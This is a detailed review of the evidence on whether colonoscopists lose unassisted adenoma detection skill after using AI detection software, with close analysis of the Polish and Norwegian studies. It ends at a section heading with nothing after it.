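# Loss of Detection Skill in Clinicians After AI Assistance Is Removed: Evidence and Consequences for Practice

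## How AI-assisted detection works and how unassisted skill is measured

Computer-aided detection (CADe) is software that marks suspected lesions on a medical image or live video while a clinician examines it. Radiologists use it when they read mammograms, and dermatologists have related tools for suspicious moles. Endoscopists, who inspect the gut with a flexible camera, use it to look for adenomas, which are benign growths in the large bowel that can become cancer.

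Detection software is meant to catch lesions that clinicians overlook, but clinicians who work with it for months could become worse at finding lesions on their own. This would matter whenever the software is off or out of order. Much of the current debate goes back to a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It found that the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after four Polish centres introduced AI. Judging such a result requires knowing how the examination is done, what the percentages count and in what sense the doctors were "without AI".

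### One colonoscopy from start to finish

Before a colonoscopy, the patient empties the bowel with a strong laxative. The endoscopist then pushes the colonoscope, a flexible tube with a light and a camera at its tip, up to the caecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins. Most of the searching happens as the endoscopist draws the instrument out, rinsing the lining, looking behind its folds and watching the picture on a monitor. US specialist societies want this withdrawal to average more than eight minutes in normal examinations without a biopsy, according to *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Schoenfeld, 2024).

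Doctors usually turn CADe on when they start withdrawing the colonoscope. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, advised the 13 doctors in their Norwegian trial to do this, though two reported having it on for the whole examination. Their system, GI Genius, sits between the video processor and the monitor. When part of the live picture resembles a polyp, the device puts a green square over it and makes a short sound. Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* that such systems mostly run on convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from large sets of images in which people have already marked the polyps.

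According to the manufacturer's figures in a US Food and Drug Administration clearance document (FDA, 2026), GI Genius detects 88% of lesions. Its detection rate in individual frames is lower. Across 150 videos with 338 polyps, it marked 60% of the frames that showed a polyp and 1.8% of the frames that did not. A polyp normally stays in view for many frames, so the software has many chances to detect it. False alarms are frequent but mostly brief, with 97 per patient lasting under half a second and 10 lasting longer.

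A square may appear at the edge of the screen, as in a case that *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026) shows in two pictures. The polyp is at the very edge of the view in the first, and the endoscopist has brought it to the centre in the second. The doctor then decides how to respond. FDA's *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening* lists a closer look, a tissue sample and removal among the possible responses. Often the right response is to ignore the square, because a bubble or a scrap of stool triggered it.

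Doctors differ considerably in how they respond to CADe alerts. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors had learned to disregard the false ones, while most of the late-career group found the alert boxes distracting and stopped using the system. Thirteen interviews cannot establish how common each habit is, but they suggest that "exposure to AI" can mean anything from relying closely on the system to switching it off. A study that records only whether the equipment was in the room will group these doctors together.

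If the growth looks real, the endoscopist removes it, typically with a wire snare passed through the colonoscope, and sends it to a laboratory. A pathologist there examines the tissue under a microscope (histology) to determine whether the polyp was an adenoma, some other precancerous growth or harmless tissue.

Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* that CADe can detect only lesions on lining that the camera has properly exposed. It will not mark an adenoma behind a fold that the endoscopist never opened out. Unassisted detection therefore requires both bringing the whole surface into view and recognising what is on it, and CADe helps only with recognition.

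### Counting what clinicians find

Endoscopists cannot judge their own detection by feel, since a missed polyp leaves no impression. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* makes this point and recalls a 1997 study in which patients had two colonoscopies in succession: individual doctors missed between 17% and 48% of adenomas. Results like these led the profession to start counting. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

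ADR = (colonoscopies with at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies) × 100%

If a doctor performs ten colonoscopies and finds one adenoma in each of two patients, four in a third and none in the other seven, the ADR is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. The patient with four adenomas counts once, so the ADR would still be 30% if the doctor had found only one of the four. *Effect of a distal attachment cuff on adenoma detection rate* calls this the "one and done" phenomenon. The usual remedy is to also report the mean number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which in this example would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

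A higher ADR is associated with a lower risk of later bowel cancer, so professional bodies set targets for it. Definitions of ADR differ in which patients they count. The 2024 US definition that Schoenfeld summarises covers people from about age 45 who come for screening, for surveillance after earlier polyps or because of symptoms. It excludes incomplete examinations and patients with a positive stool test, and its target is 35%. *2024 Priority Colonoscopy Quality Indicators* (Deliwala, 2024) splits that target into 40% for men and 30% for women. Budzyń and colleagues counted every eligible patient, including those with an incomplete examination or a poorly cleaned bowel. They counted cancers along with adenomas and excluded sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale precancerous growths that are easy to miss. An ADR of 25% in one study and 35% in another may therefore be weak evidence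 of which doctors are better, and it is safer to compare rates within one study that uses one definition.

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel and how well the doctor recognises subtle lesions, according to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*. It can still mislead as a measure of skill because it also depends on how many patients have an adenoma to find. Adenomas become more common with age and are more common in men. People under surveillance have had polyps before and tend to develop more.

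Studies usually express such effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. If the detection rate is 40% in men and 30% in women, the odds ratio is (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (30 ÷ 70), or 1.56. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and if it includes 1, the study has not ruled out the possibility of no difference.

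In the Polish data, the odds ratio for adenoma detection was 1.78 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.30) for men compared with women, and 3.60 (2.74 to 4.72) for patients aged 60 or over compared with younger patients. The reason for referral matters about as much. *Adenoma detection rate by colonoscopy in real-world population-based studies*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies with 3.6 million patients, reported average ADRs of 42.9% for surveillance, 33.3% for screening and 24.7% for patients with symptoms.

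A change in the mix of patients can lower an endoscopist's ADR even when their skill stays the same. Based on those averages, if half of the patients in spring come for surveillance and half with symptoms, the expected ADR is about 34%. If only a fifth come for surveillance by autumn, the expected ADR is about 28%, a drop of more than five points. Researchers try to correct for this with statistical models that include age, sex and referral reason, but they can adjust only for information that was recorded. In the Polish study, the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients.

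Norway uses a different measure, PDR-5, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The national registry, Gastronet, prefers it because it correlates with ADR and needs no laboratory result. It also counts serrated lesions and excludes the tiny polyps that seldom turn into cancer. Its weakness is that endoscopists estimate polyp size by eye against an instrument such as the snare, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that less experienced doctors estimate too high. A doctor's PDR-5 will also shift if their size estimates change over time.

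Image reading is measured by sensitivity and recall rate. Sensitivity is the share of the lesions present that the reader finds. Recall rate is the share of screened people whom the reader calls back for more tests. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 mammograms, eight of which show a cancer, and recalls 50 women, six of them with cancer. Sensitivity is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, and the recall rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. Both measures are needed because a radiologist who recalled everyone would have perfect sensitivity without identifying who needs more tests.

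Sensitivity is the better measure of skill because it is the share of existing lesions that a clinician finds. Researchers in radiology can measure it by giving readers a fixed set of images with known answers, once with AI and once without. In a live colonoscopy, nobody knows how many adenomas the bowel contains, so the nearest substitute is a second colonoscopy straight after the first. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 15,000 such double examinations in which the first pass missed 26% of adenomas. The true figure is probably higher because the second pass will have missed some too. Double examinations are a burden on patients, so studies of routine practice mostly use ADR or PDR-5 instead.

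### Deskilling, reduced search effort and automation bias

Writers on this subject often conflate several problems. For example, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* equates over-reliance on AI with automation bias and treats it as the cause of deskilling. Distinguishing these problems helps because they call for different remedies.

Deskilling is the decline of an ability a clinician once had, caused by relying on a tool. For example, an endoscopist who used to recognise the faint outline of a sessile serrated lesion now mistakes one for normal lining, even when looking directly at it, carefully and without rushing.

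Reduced search effort means looking less thoroughly while the ability to detect lesions is intact. An endoscopist who has grown used to the software's green squares hurries past the folds and looks mostly at the middle of the screen, but finds as much as before when reminded to slow down. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy video with CADe than without it. This is consistent with reduced search effort, but the study compared examinations with and without the software and did not track viewers' habits after a period of use.

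Automation bias is relying on a machine when it is wrong, whether it flags something incorrectly or fails to flag something it should. For example, an endoscopist might wonder about a slightly raised patch but move on because the software draws no square around it, and so miss an adenoma.

Automation bias can occur only while the clinician believes the AI is working. Deskilling is hard to detect under those same conditions because the software catches many of the lesions the clinician misses. Suppose a doctor working alone recognises 80% of the adenomas that come into view, the software marks 88% of them, and the two miss lesions independently of each other. Together they catch 97.6%. If the doctor's unassisted rate then falls 15 points to 65%, the joint rate falls only to 95.8%, a change that would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between patients. In practice, the errors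 are not independent, because flat lesions are difficult for both people and software, so the software compensates for less of the lost skill than this example suggests. Even so, if a clinic measures detection only with the AI on, its doctors could lose a great deal of skill without anyone noticing.

The only way to detect deskilling is to measure performance with the AI off and compare it with an earlier AI-off measurement. A lower adenoma detection rate (ADR) alone does not prove deskilling, because the rate also falls when doctors can still recognise lesions but put less effort into looking for them.

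### Four ways of being without AI

Researchers and journalists speak of the "withdrawal" of AI. The word is confusing because in colonoscopy it already means pulling back the colonoscope. When applied to AI, it also covers at least four situations.

In interleaved use, the same clinician works with AI on some days, or in some rooms, and without it in others. This happened at the Polish centres, where a trial assigned patients to AI or standard colonoscopy by date and the AI processor switched on or off automatically. The doctors there never stopped using AI, although Fortune (2025) described them as having had the tools "taken away". Their unassisted days fell between assisted ones, so any habit they had formed with the software had no time to fade.

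Permanent removal means that AI use ends after a period of exposure. In the Norwegian trial, each doctor worked first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried GI Genius for three months, saw no gain in ADR and did not continue. After permanent removal, the clinician knows that no box will appear and has weeks or months to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues stress this contrast with the Polish design and suggest that a decline might show up during exposure and disappear some time after it ends, in which case the findings of both kinds of study could be correct.

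When the system fails unexpectedly in the middle of a list of patients, the doctor carries on with no time to readjust. An unnoticed failure carries a further danger. GI Genius displays no detection square when it finds nothing, so an endoscopist who does not realise that the software has stopped could show automation bias by taking the absence of a square to mean that there are no lesions.

The last case is a move to a clinic without AI, for instance when a doctor who has used it for years takes a job at a smaller hospital. As with permanent removal, the loss of AI is lasting and the doctor knows about it in advance. But the colonoscopes, the nurses and, most importantly, the patients change on the same day, so a simple comparison of the doctor's ADR before and after the move could not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of losing the software.

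## The Polish study of colonoscopies on days without AI

The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI because their four centres had joined ACCEPT (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention), a randomised trial of CADe in bowel cancer screening. The trial is still running, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*. The alternation is meant for people who come for screening, but the date also determines whether doctors use AI for patients who come for other reasons, such as symptoms or earlier polyps. Budzyń and colleagues studied these other patients, whose examinations they call diagnostic colonoscopies, and published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

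### Autumn without AI, winter with AI on some days

The centres are in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. They began using ENDO-AID, a detection system made by Olympus, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The study covered 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022, and compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the centres began using the software with unassisted colonoscopies from the three months after. The researchers skipped the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the start, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. They also excluded patients with inflammatory bowel disease, a previous bowel resection or a known lesion, and any doctor who had not performed colonoscopies in both periods.

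This left 19 endoscopists, 16 of them physicians and three general surgeons. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and the paper's statistical model counts experience from graduation from medical school.

After the software arrived, these doctors used it in 734 of the 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis, just over half. The study therefore measures how regular users of AI perform without it, and has no data on doctors who have stopped using it.

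Even people close to the subject have been imprecise about this point. In their later reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that detection fell "once AI was withdrawn". The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also describes a fall after withdrawal and adds that it was largest among less experienced endoscopists, although the study included no inexperienced endoscopists.

### Fewer patients with adenomas, but as many advanced ones

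An advanced adenoma is one whose size or tissue features give it a higher risk of becoming cancer. The table shows what the doctors found without AI in each period, according to Budzyń and colleagues.

| Measure | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
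| Adenomas per patient with at least one | 1.91 | 1.92 | +0.01 (−0.34 to 0.36) |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | +0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Colonoscopies that found a cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) | not significant |

If the earlier ADR had held, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients. They found adenomas in 145 patients, about 39 fewer. After adjustment for the patients' sex, age group and reason for referral, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after AI exposure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

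*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the role of human judgment, notes that two other measures in the table, adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, and finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weak for adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell by a fifth, the same proportion as ADR. The confidence interval for that drop only just includes zero, because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient.

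The result for advanced adenomas is only weakly reassuring, because the study could easily have missed a drop of a fifth. The doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas before AI and 40 after. A drop of a fifth would have lowered the rate by about 0.012 per colonoscopy, well inside the confidence interval of 0.03 either way. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a reason to expect no drop, which is that cancers and large polyps are more obvious than small polyps. This is plausible, but the doctors found 14 cancers in all, too few to confirm it.

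The table shows that the number of adenomas per patient with at least one stayed at 1.9. If the doctors had overlooked one adenoma in five at random, this number would have fallen. ADR would have fallen too, but by less than a fifth, because the doctors would still have found at least one adenoma in many of the patients who had several. A steady number is what one would expect if fewer of the later patients had adenomas, or if the doctors' attention lapsed for whole examinations at a time. This is only a hint about the cause, because the interval is wide.

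### Which centres and doctors changed most

ADR fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 (−17.4 to 0.6) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 (−10.3 to 8.7) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 (−21.4 to −2.8) |
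| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 (−11.9 to 4.2) |

The later counts are the paper's totals minus the earlier counts, and the intervals for Centres 2 and 4 are calculated from those counts. The same arithmetic shows that the upper limit for Centre 3, printed in the paper as 2.8, should be −2.8.

Centres 1 and 3 had the highest rates at the start, and their rates dropped the most. Siddique concluded from this pattern that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that the pattern surprised them because they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

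A more ordinary explanation, which the paper mentions, is regression to the mean. A centre's ADR over three months reflects both its usual performance and luck. The centre with the highest figure has probably had some good luck, so its next figure will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. Centre 3's 39.7% came from 199 examinations and has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so luck could have raised it by several points.

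Regression to the mean undermines the claim that top performers suffer most. It is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because it should also have raised detection rates at the low centres, and the rates at Centres 2 and 4 did not rise. The paper suggests that these two centres had less room to fall.

The results were just as uneven between female and male doctors. Among the five women, ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, a change of −15.1 points (−24.1 to −6.0). Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change of −2.9 points (−8.0 to 2.3). If each group had kept its earlier rate, the women would have found adenomas in 26 more patients and the men in about 14 more. The five women performed about a quarter of the later examinations but account for about two thirds of the shortfall. The study doesn't explain why women would respond differently to AI. Their starting rate was unusually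 high, so regression to the mean may have contributed here too. Some of them may also have worked at Centre 3, which had a similar starting rate.

The difference between physicians and surgeons was smaller. The physicians' ADR fell by 6.1 percentage points (−11.0 to −1.2) and the surgeons' by 8.3 (−18.9 to 2.4, after correction of another misprinted sign). The surgeons' figure is very imprecise because they performed only 198 examinations.

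ADR fell by 6.7 points in women under 60 (−12.8 to −0.6), by 8.1 in older women (−16.5 to 0.3) and by 8.0 in men under 60 (−16.9 to 0.8). In men of 60 and over it rose by 1.6 points. The paper gives an interval of −9.8 to 3.0 for these older men, which is not centred on 1.6, and the upper limit should probably read 13.0. Adenomas are most common in older men, so it would be odd for a general loss of skill to leave their ADR unchanged. But the interval is so wide that a drop of six points in this group is still possible.

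Only four doctors had a higher ADR afterwards. This suggests that the decline was not limited to the five women, although individual results mean little in a study of this size. Each doctor contributed an average of about 42 examinations before AI arrived and 34 after. A doctor whose true ADR stayed at 25% would still show a change of more than ten points, up or down, about one time in three. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that his own ADR might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. Pooling all the doctors' results removes much of this chance variation, which is why the overall fall is statistically significant and most of the smaller comparisons are not.

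### Poland suspended screening at the same time

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme from 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI systems arrived, until December. The suspension had an administrative background. Medexpress' *Changes in screening for colorectal cancer* explains that in 2022 the National Health Fund took over the financing of screening colonoscopy from an older cancer programme. The Polish Ministry of Health (2022) did not issue the regulation that listed bowel cancer screening among the guaranteed services until 24 June.

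The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI was introduced, so most of the later examinations they counted must have taken place after screening was suspended. The suspension could therefore explain nearly everything they attribute to AI exposure.

The suspension freed appointments, which the centres used to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that this increase in workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors rushed or tired. He added that new technology often brings changes in workflow, which the study did not measure.

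The workload argument is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because the figure of 795 excludes the screening colonoscopies that the centres were still performing in the autumn. If diagnostic patients took over those appointments, the doctors may have been no busier than before. The count may also be a poor measure of demand, because each centre contributed between 197 and 201 examinations in the first period, and the paper does not explain why these totals are so similar.

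The waiting list is a bigger problem. Patients a centre can see only when it has spare capacity are probably less urgent cases than those it was already seeing, and they may have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the suspension is a potential confounding factor, a change other than AI that could have affected the result, and they have no data to rule it out.

### Different patients

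The two groups of patients also differed in measurable ways. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, and the share of patients who had sedation rose from 77.1% to 81.9%. The researchers argue that both changes should have raised ADR, which would make the fall more striking.

Their own figures give this argument little support. Doctors found adenomas in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women, so the extra men would have raised ADR by only about half a point. Sedation made no clear difference in their data. The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. The two medians and the overall age split imply that the share of patients aged 60 or over fell from at least 54% to at most 50%. ADR was 35.6% in that age group and 14.8% in younger patients, so the change in age would have lowered the overall rate by at least 0.9 points. The shifts in sex and age roughly cancel out,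 and adjusting for them only moves the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69.

The adjustment for referral reason is much cruder because the statistical model has only two categories, alarm symptoms (such as bleeding or weight loss) and everything else. Surveillance patients, who tend to have more adenomas, are in the same category as patients with a change in bowel habits and the 37% whose reason for referral is unknown. The model could not correct for changes in the proportions of these groups.

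The fall in ADR within every referral category, including the unknown one, is a better answer to this criticism. The drop ranged from 4.2 points among patients with other symptoms (−11.6 to 3.3) to 20.8 points among those with a positive stool blood test (−56.2 to 14.7). None of these drops was significant by itself, but a shift of patients between categories is unlikely to have caused all of them. The patients within each category could still have changed. For example, if the new patients from the waiting list had milder symptoms than the earlier ones, the records would place both in the same group.

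Zhou thinks some confounding of this kind is likely to remain. She also notes that it is unclear whether the researchers randomised all of the later patients to a day without AI. This matters more for comparing days with and without AI after the software arrived than for the main comparison, where randomisation could not make the winter's patients resemble the autumn's.

### Season, speed of change and missing withdrawal times

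The periods compared also fall in different seasons, autumn and winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends among the possible explanations. Figures for the same months of the previous year would have helped show how much ADR at these centres normally varies.

The researchers respond that they kept the window short to limit such effects, and that very experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so little time. But if three months is too short for an expert's skills to drift for other reasons, it is hard to see why it would be long enough for AI to erode them. Osmani raised this doubt and suggested that the doctors might instead have changed their habits. Johan Hulleman, who helped lead a study of AI assistance in reading mammograms, told Michigan Public (2025) that he was sceptical for similar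 reasons.

A change of habit could happen much faster than a loss of skill. Romańczyk suggested such a change in the same report, saying that doctors are "subconsciously waiting for the green box to come out" and so pay less attention, but he said he was not sure of the cause.

The most useful missing information is how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The researchers used existing records that did not include withdrawal times, which they list as a limitation. A 2026 study, *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, found a continuous relationship between withdrawal time and detection. Recorded withdrawal time usually includes the minutes a doctor spends removing polyps, so finding polyps makes it longer. That study therefore measured each endoscopist's inspection time in examinations where the doctor removed nothing.

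If similar figures existed for the Polish centres, a shorter inspection time on days without AI would suggest that the doctors were searching less. An unchanged time would suggest that they recognised less of what they saw, or that there was less to find. The figures still could not show whether AI was the cause, because doctors can hurry when their lists are crowded or because they rely on the software.

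### Each doctor has a baseline, but all share one change

The odds ratio of 0.69 comes from a mixed-effects logistic regression. In words, the model is:

log odds of finding an adenoma = overall baseline + the doctor's own offset + effect of AI exposure + effects of the patient's sex, age group and referral reason

The model gives each doctor an offset, which allows some endoscopists to find more adenomas than others throughout the study, but it estimates a single odds ratio for the effect of AI exposure and applies it to everyone. Under this model, a doctor who starts with a detection rate of 40% should fall to about 32%, and one who starts at 20% should fall to about 15%.

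In an invented example, two doctors each perform 100 colonoscopies before AI arrives and 100 unassisted ones afterwards. The first doctor's ADR falls from 40% to 20%, while the second doctor's stays at 20%. An analysis that gives each doctor a separate baseline but assumes the same change for both produces an odds ratio of about 0.59, with a confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.93. Two doctors, only one of whom changed, are far too few to show what would happen to a third. The result still looks like good evidence that AI exposure lowers detection, because the analysis produces a narrow interval by treating the 400 examinations as 400 pieces of evidence about a common effect.

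The problem is less severe with 19 doctors, but the large gap between the five women and the 14 men suggests that the changes varied from doctor to doctor. A model that gave each doctor a separate baseline and a separate change would probably produce a wider interval around 0.69, by an amount that depends on the data for individual doctors.

As a rough check, counting each of the four centres as one observation gives an average change of −6.3 points, with an interval of −14.2 to 1.6. This test is deliberately severe, since four observations can establish very little. The evidence for a fall at these centres that winter is fairly strong, but it is much weaker for a similar fall at other centres.

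### What the three detection rates can and cannot separate

Budzyń and colleagues report an ADR of 25.3% (186 of 734) for the doctors' colonoscopies with AI. This is higher than the 22.4% on days without AI but lower than the 28.4% from before the software was introduced. Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy* put the rate with AI at around 28%, which would mean that AI kept detection at its old level, but the figures in the paper do not support this.

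Three things could have contributed to these rates:

- T, the time shift, is the change that would have happened that winter without any AI, for example because the patients were different.
- D, deskilling in a loose sense, is the change in the doctors' own detection that exposure to AI caused, whether through lost ability or less searching.
- B, the AI benefit, is what the software adds while it is on.

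If these effects simply add up, and if D is the same on both kinds of day, then:

Days without AI: T + D = 22.4 − 28.4 = −6.0 points

Days with AI: T + D + B = 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 points

Subtracting the first line from the second gives B = 2.9 points. But T and D appear only as a sum, so we can't work out either one. The following combinations fit the three detection rates equally well.

| Explanation | T | D | B |
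|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposure caused the whole fall | 0 | −6.0 | +2.9 |
| AI exposure had no effect on the doctors | −6.0 | 0 | +2.9 |
| Each caused half | −3.0 | −3.0 | +2.9 |
| The later patients had more adenomas, which hid part of the damage | +2.0 | −8.0 | +2.9 |

More patients from the same centres and months would make the −6.0 more precise but would not separate it into its components. To separate them, researchers would need to estimate T from another source, such as similar Polish centres that had no AI that winter.

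Even the value of B is uncertain. The counts give an interval of about −1.5 to 7.5 points for the gap between days with and without AI, so chance could explain the whole gap. The calculation also assumes that D is the same whether the AI is on or off. If doctors search less carefully when the software is running because they rely on it, the 2.9 points are its benefit minus that loss.

The first row of the table implies that, if AI exposure caused the whole fall, introducing the software lowered detection even when it was switched on. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which the paper cites, found that AI raised ADR by 8.1 points. The paper suggests that exposure to AI had also depressed the unassisted results in such trials. A simpler possibility is that something else, such as the change in patients after screening stopped, lowered detection on days with and without AI. Chance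 may also have played a part, since the adjusted odds ratio for days with AI compared with the period before was 0.80 (0.63 to 1.02). Some mixture of changes over time and AI exposure seems more plausible than either alone, but the study cannot show how much each contributed.

### The authors' reply to their critics

Early reactions treated the result as fairly solid. In a commentary accompanying the paper, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

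By December 2025, Budzyń and colleagues were more cautious. Replying to three letters in the journal, they described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and said that high-quality clinical studies still had to determine whether the effect was real. They now wanted trials that paid close attention to control conditions and to changes in skill over time. This position better fits what a before-and-after comparison can support.

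In one of the letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov of Sheba Medical Center in Israel raised a concern about sessile serrated lesions. The study team had left these out of ADR so that its figures would be comparable with older research linking ADR to later cancer. The team agreed that the effect might be larger if these lesions were included, because finding such flat lesions takes more mental effort, but it had no data on this. It gave a similar answer to Kyle Lam, who had asked about less experienced endoscopists, saying that the question was important but the evidence was scarce.

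In a more optimistic interpretation, Van de Sande and colleagues argued in their letter that the study shows skill reallocation, in which doctors shift their practice and attention from a task the tool does well to other tasks. With AI looking for polyps, an endoscopist might put more effort into exposing the whole lining or judging which lesions matter. This is possible, but the study did not measure how the doctors divided their attention. If they had exposed more of the lining on days without AI, they would probably have found more adenomas, or at least made up for some of the loss.

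Neither the letters nor the reply could show whether the doctors' detection later recovered. Romańczyk told Science in Poland that his team could not continue the comparison because the mix of patients coming to the centres had changed.

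## Colonoscopy studies that found no lasting decline

The Polish team could not continue its comparison, so evidence about longer use of AI, or about what happens after it ends, must come from other studies. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues measured the same doctors before, during and after a period with CADe. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese hospital that had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Neither study found a decline in unassisted detection, which makes a large and lasting loss less likely, but either could have missed a smaller or shorter one.

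### Norway: before, during and after AI

The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 at a university hospital, a local hospital and a busy outpatient practice. The analysis covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study and counted as experienced, and the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations without CADe (phase 1), 100 with it (phase 2) and 100 after its removal (phase 3).

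The researchers expected CADe to raise PDR-5, which counts only polyps of 5 mm or more, and the gain to last into phase 3. PDR-5 rose only among the inexperienced doctors, from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software on (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), and was 36.3% after removal. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the three phases.

The results for each doctor suggest that the inexperienced doctors did not keep more than half of their gain, although at first they appear to have done so. The changes in the last column are calculated from the counts.

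| Doctor | Phase 1, no AI | Phase 2, with AI | Phase 3, AI removed | Change from phase 1 to 3, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced 1 | 36.1% (78 of 216) | 34.3% | 28.5% (74 of 260) | −7.6 |
| Experienced 2 | 37.3% (31 of 83) | 35.0% | 38.3% (41 of 107) | +1.0 |
| Experienced 3 | 11.6% (11 of 95) | 13.0% | 9.4% (11 of 117) | −2.2 |
| Experienced 4 | 28.6% (93 of 325) | 20.5% | 25.1% (64 of 255) | −3.5 |
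| Experienced 5 | 14.3% (13 of 91) | 22.0% | 27.7% (13 of 47) | +13.4 |
| Experienced 6 | 29.4% (78 of 265) | 31.9% | 31.3% (81 of 259) | +1.8 |
| Inexperienced 1 | 22.9% (22 of 96) | 28.0% | 17.6% (3 of 17) | −5.3 |
| Inexperienced 2 | 46.2% (48 of 104) | 49.5% | 37.2% (35 of 94) | −8.9 |
| Inexperienced 3 | 35.8% (38 of 106) | 47.5% | 44.6% (50 of 112) | +8.8 |
| Inexperienced 4 | 22.0% (20 of 91) | 23.2% | 12.0% (3 of 25) | −10.0 |
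| Inexperienced 5 | 30.6% (30 of 98) | 32.6% | 30.5% (25 of 82) | −0.1 |
| Inexperienced 6 | 36.6% (26 of 71) | 47.0% | 40.2% (53 of 132) | +3.5 |
| Inexperienced 7 | 28.6% (32 of 112) | 42.7% | 28.6% (4 of 14) | 0.0 |

The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed only 17, 25 and 14 examinations in phase 3, which raised the group's average. If each of the seven doctors in the group had kept the same rate as in phase 1, about 170 of the 476 examinations in phase 3 would have found a polyp of 5 mm or more, and 173 did. The odds ratio for phase 3, which allows for differences between doctors, was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The inexperienced doctors found more while the software was on and returned to roughly their old level without it.

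Pedersen and colleagues classify three of the inexperienced doctors as deskilled, two as unchanged and two as upskilled, and three of the experienced doctors as deskilled and three as upskilled. These labels are stronger than the data justify, because none of the 13 changes is statistically significant by itself. The first inexperienced doctor was classified as deskilled after finding polyps in 3 of 17 examinations, which is compatible with a true detection rate between about 6% and 41%. Finding a polyp in one more patient would have put this doctor among the upskilled.

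### How large a loss the Norwegian result leaves open

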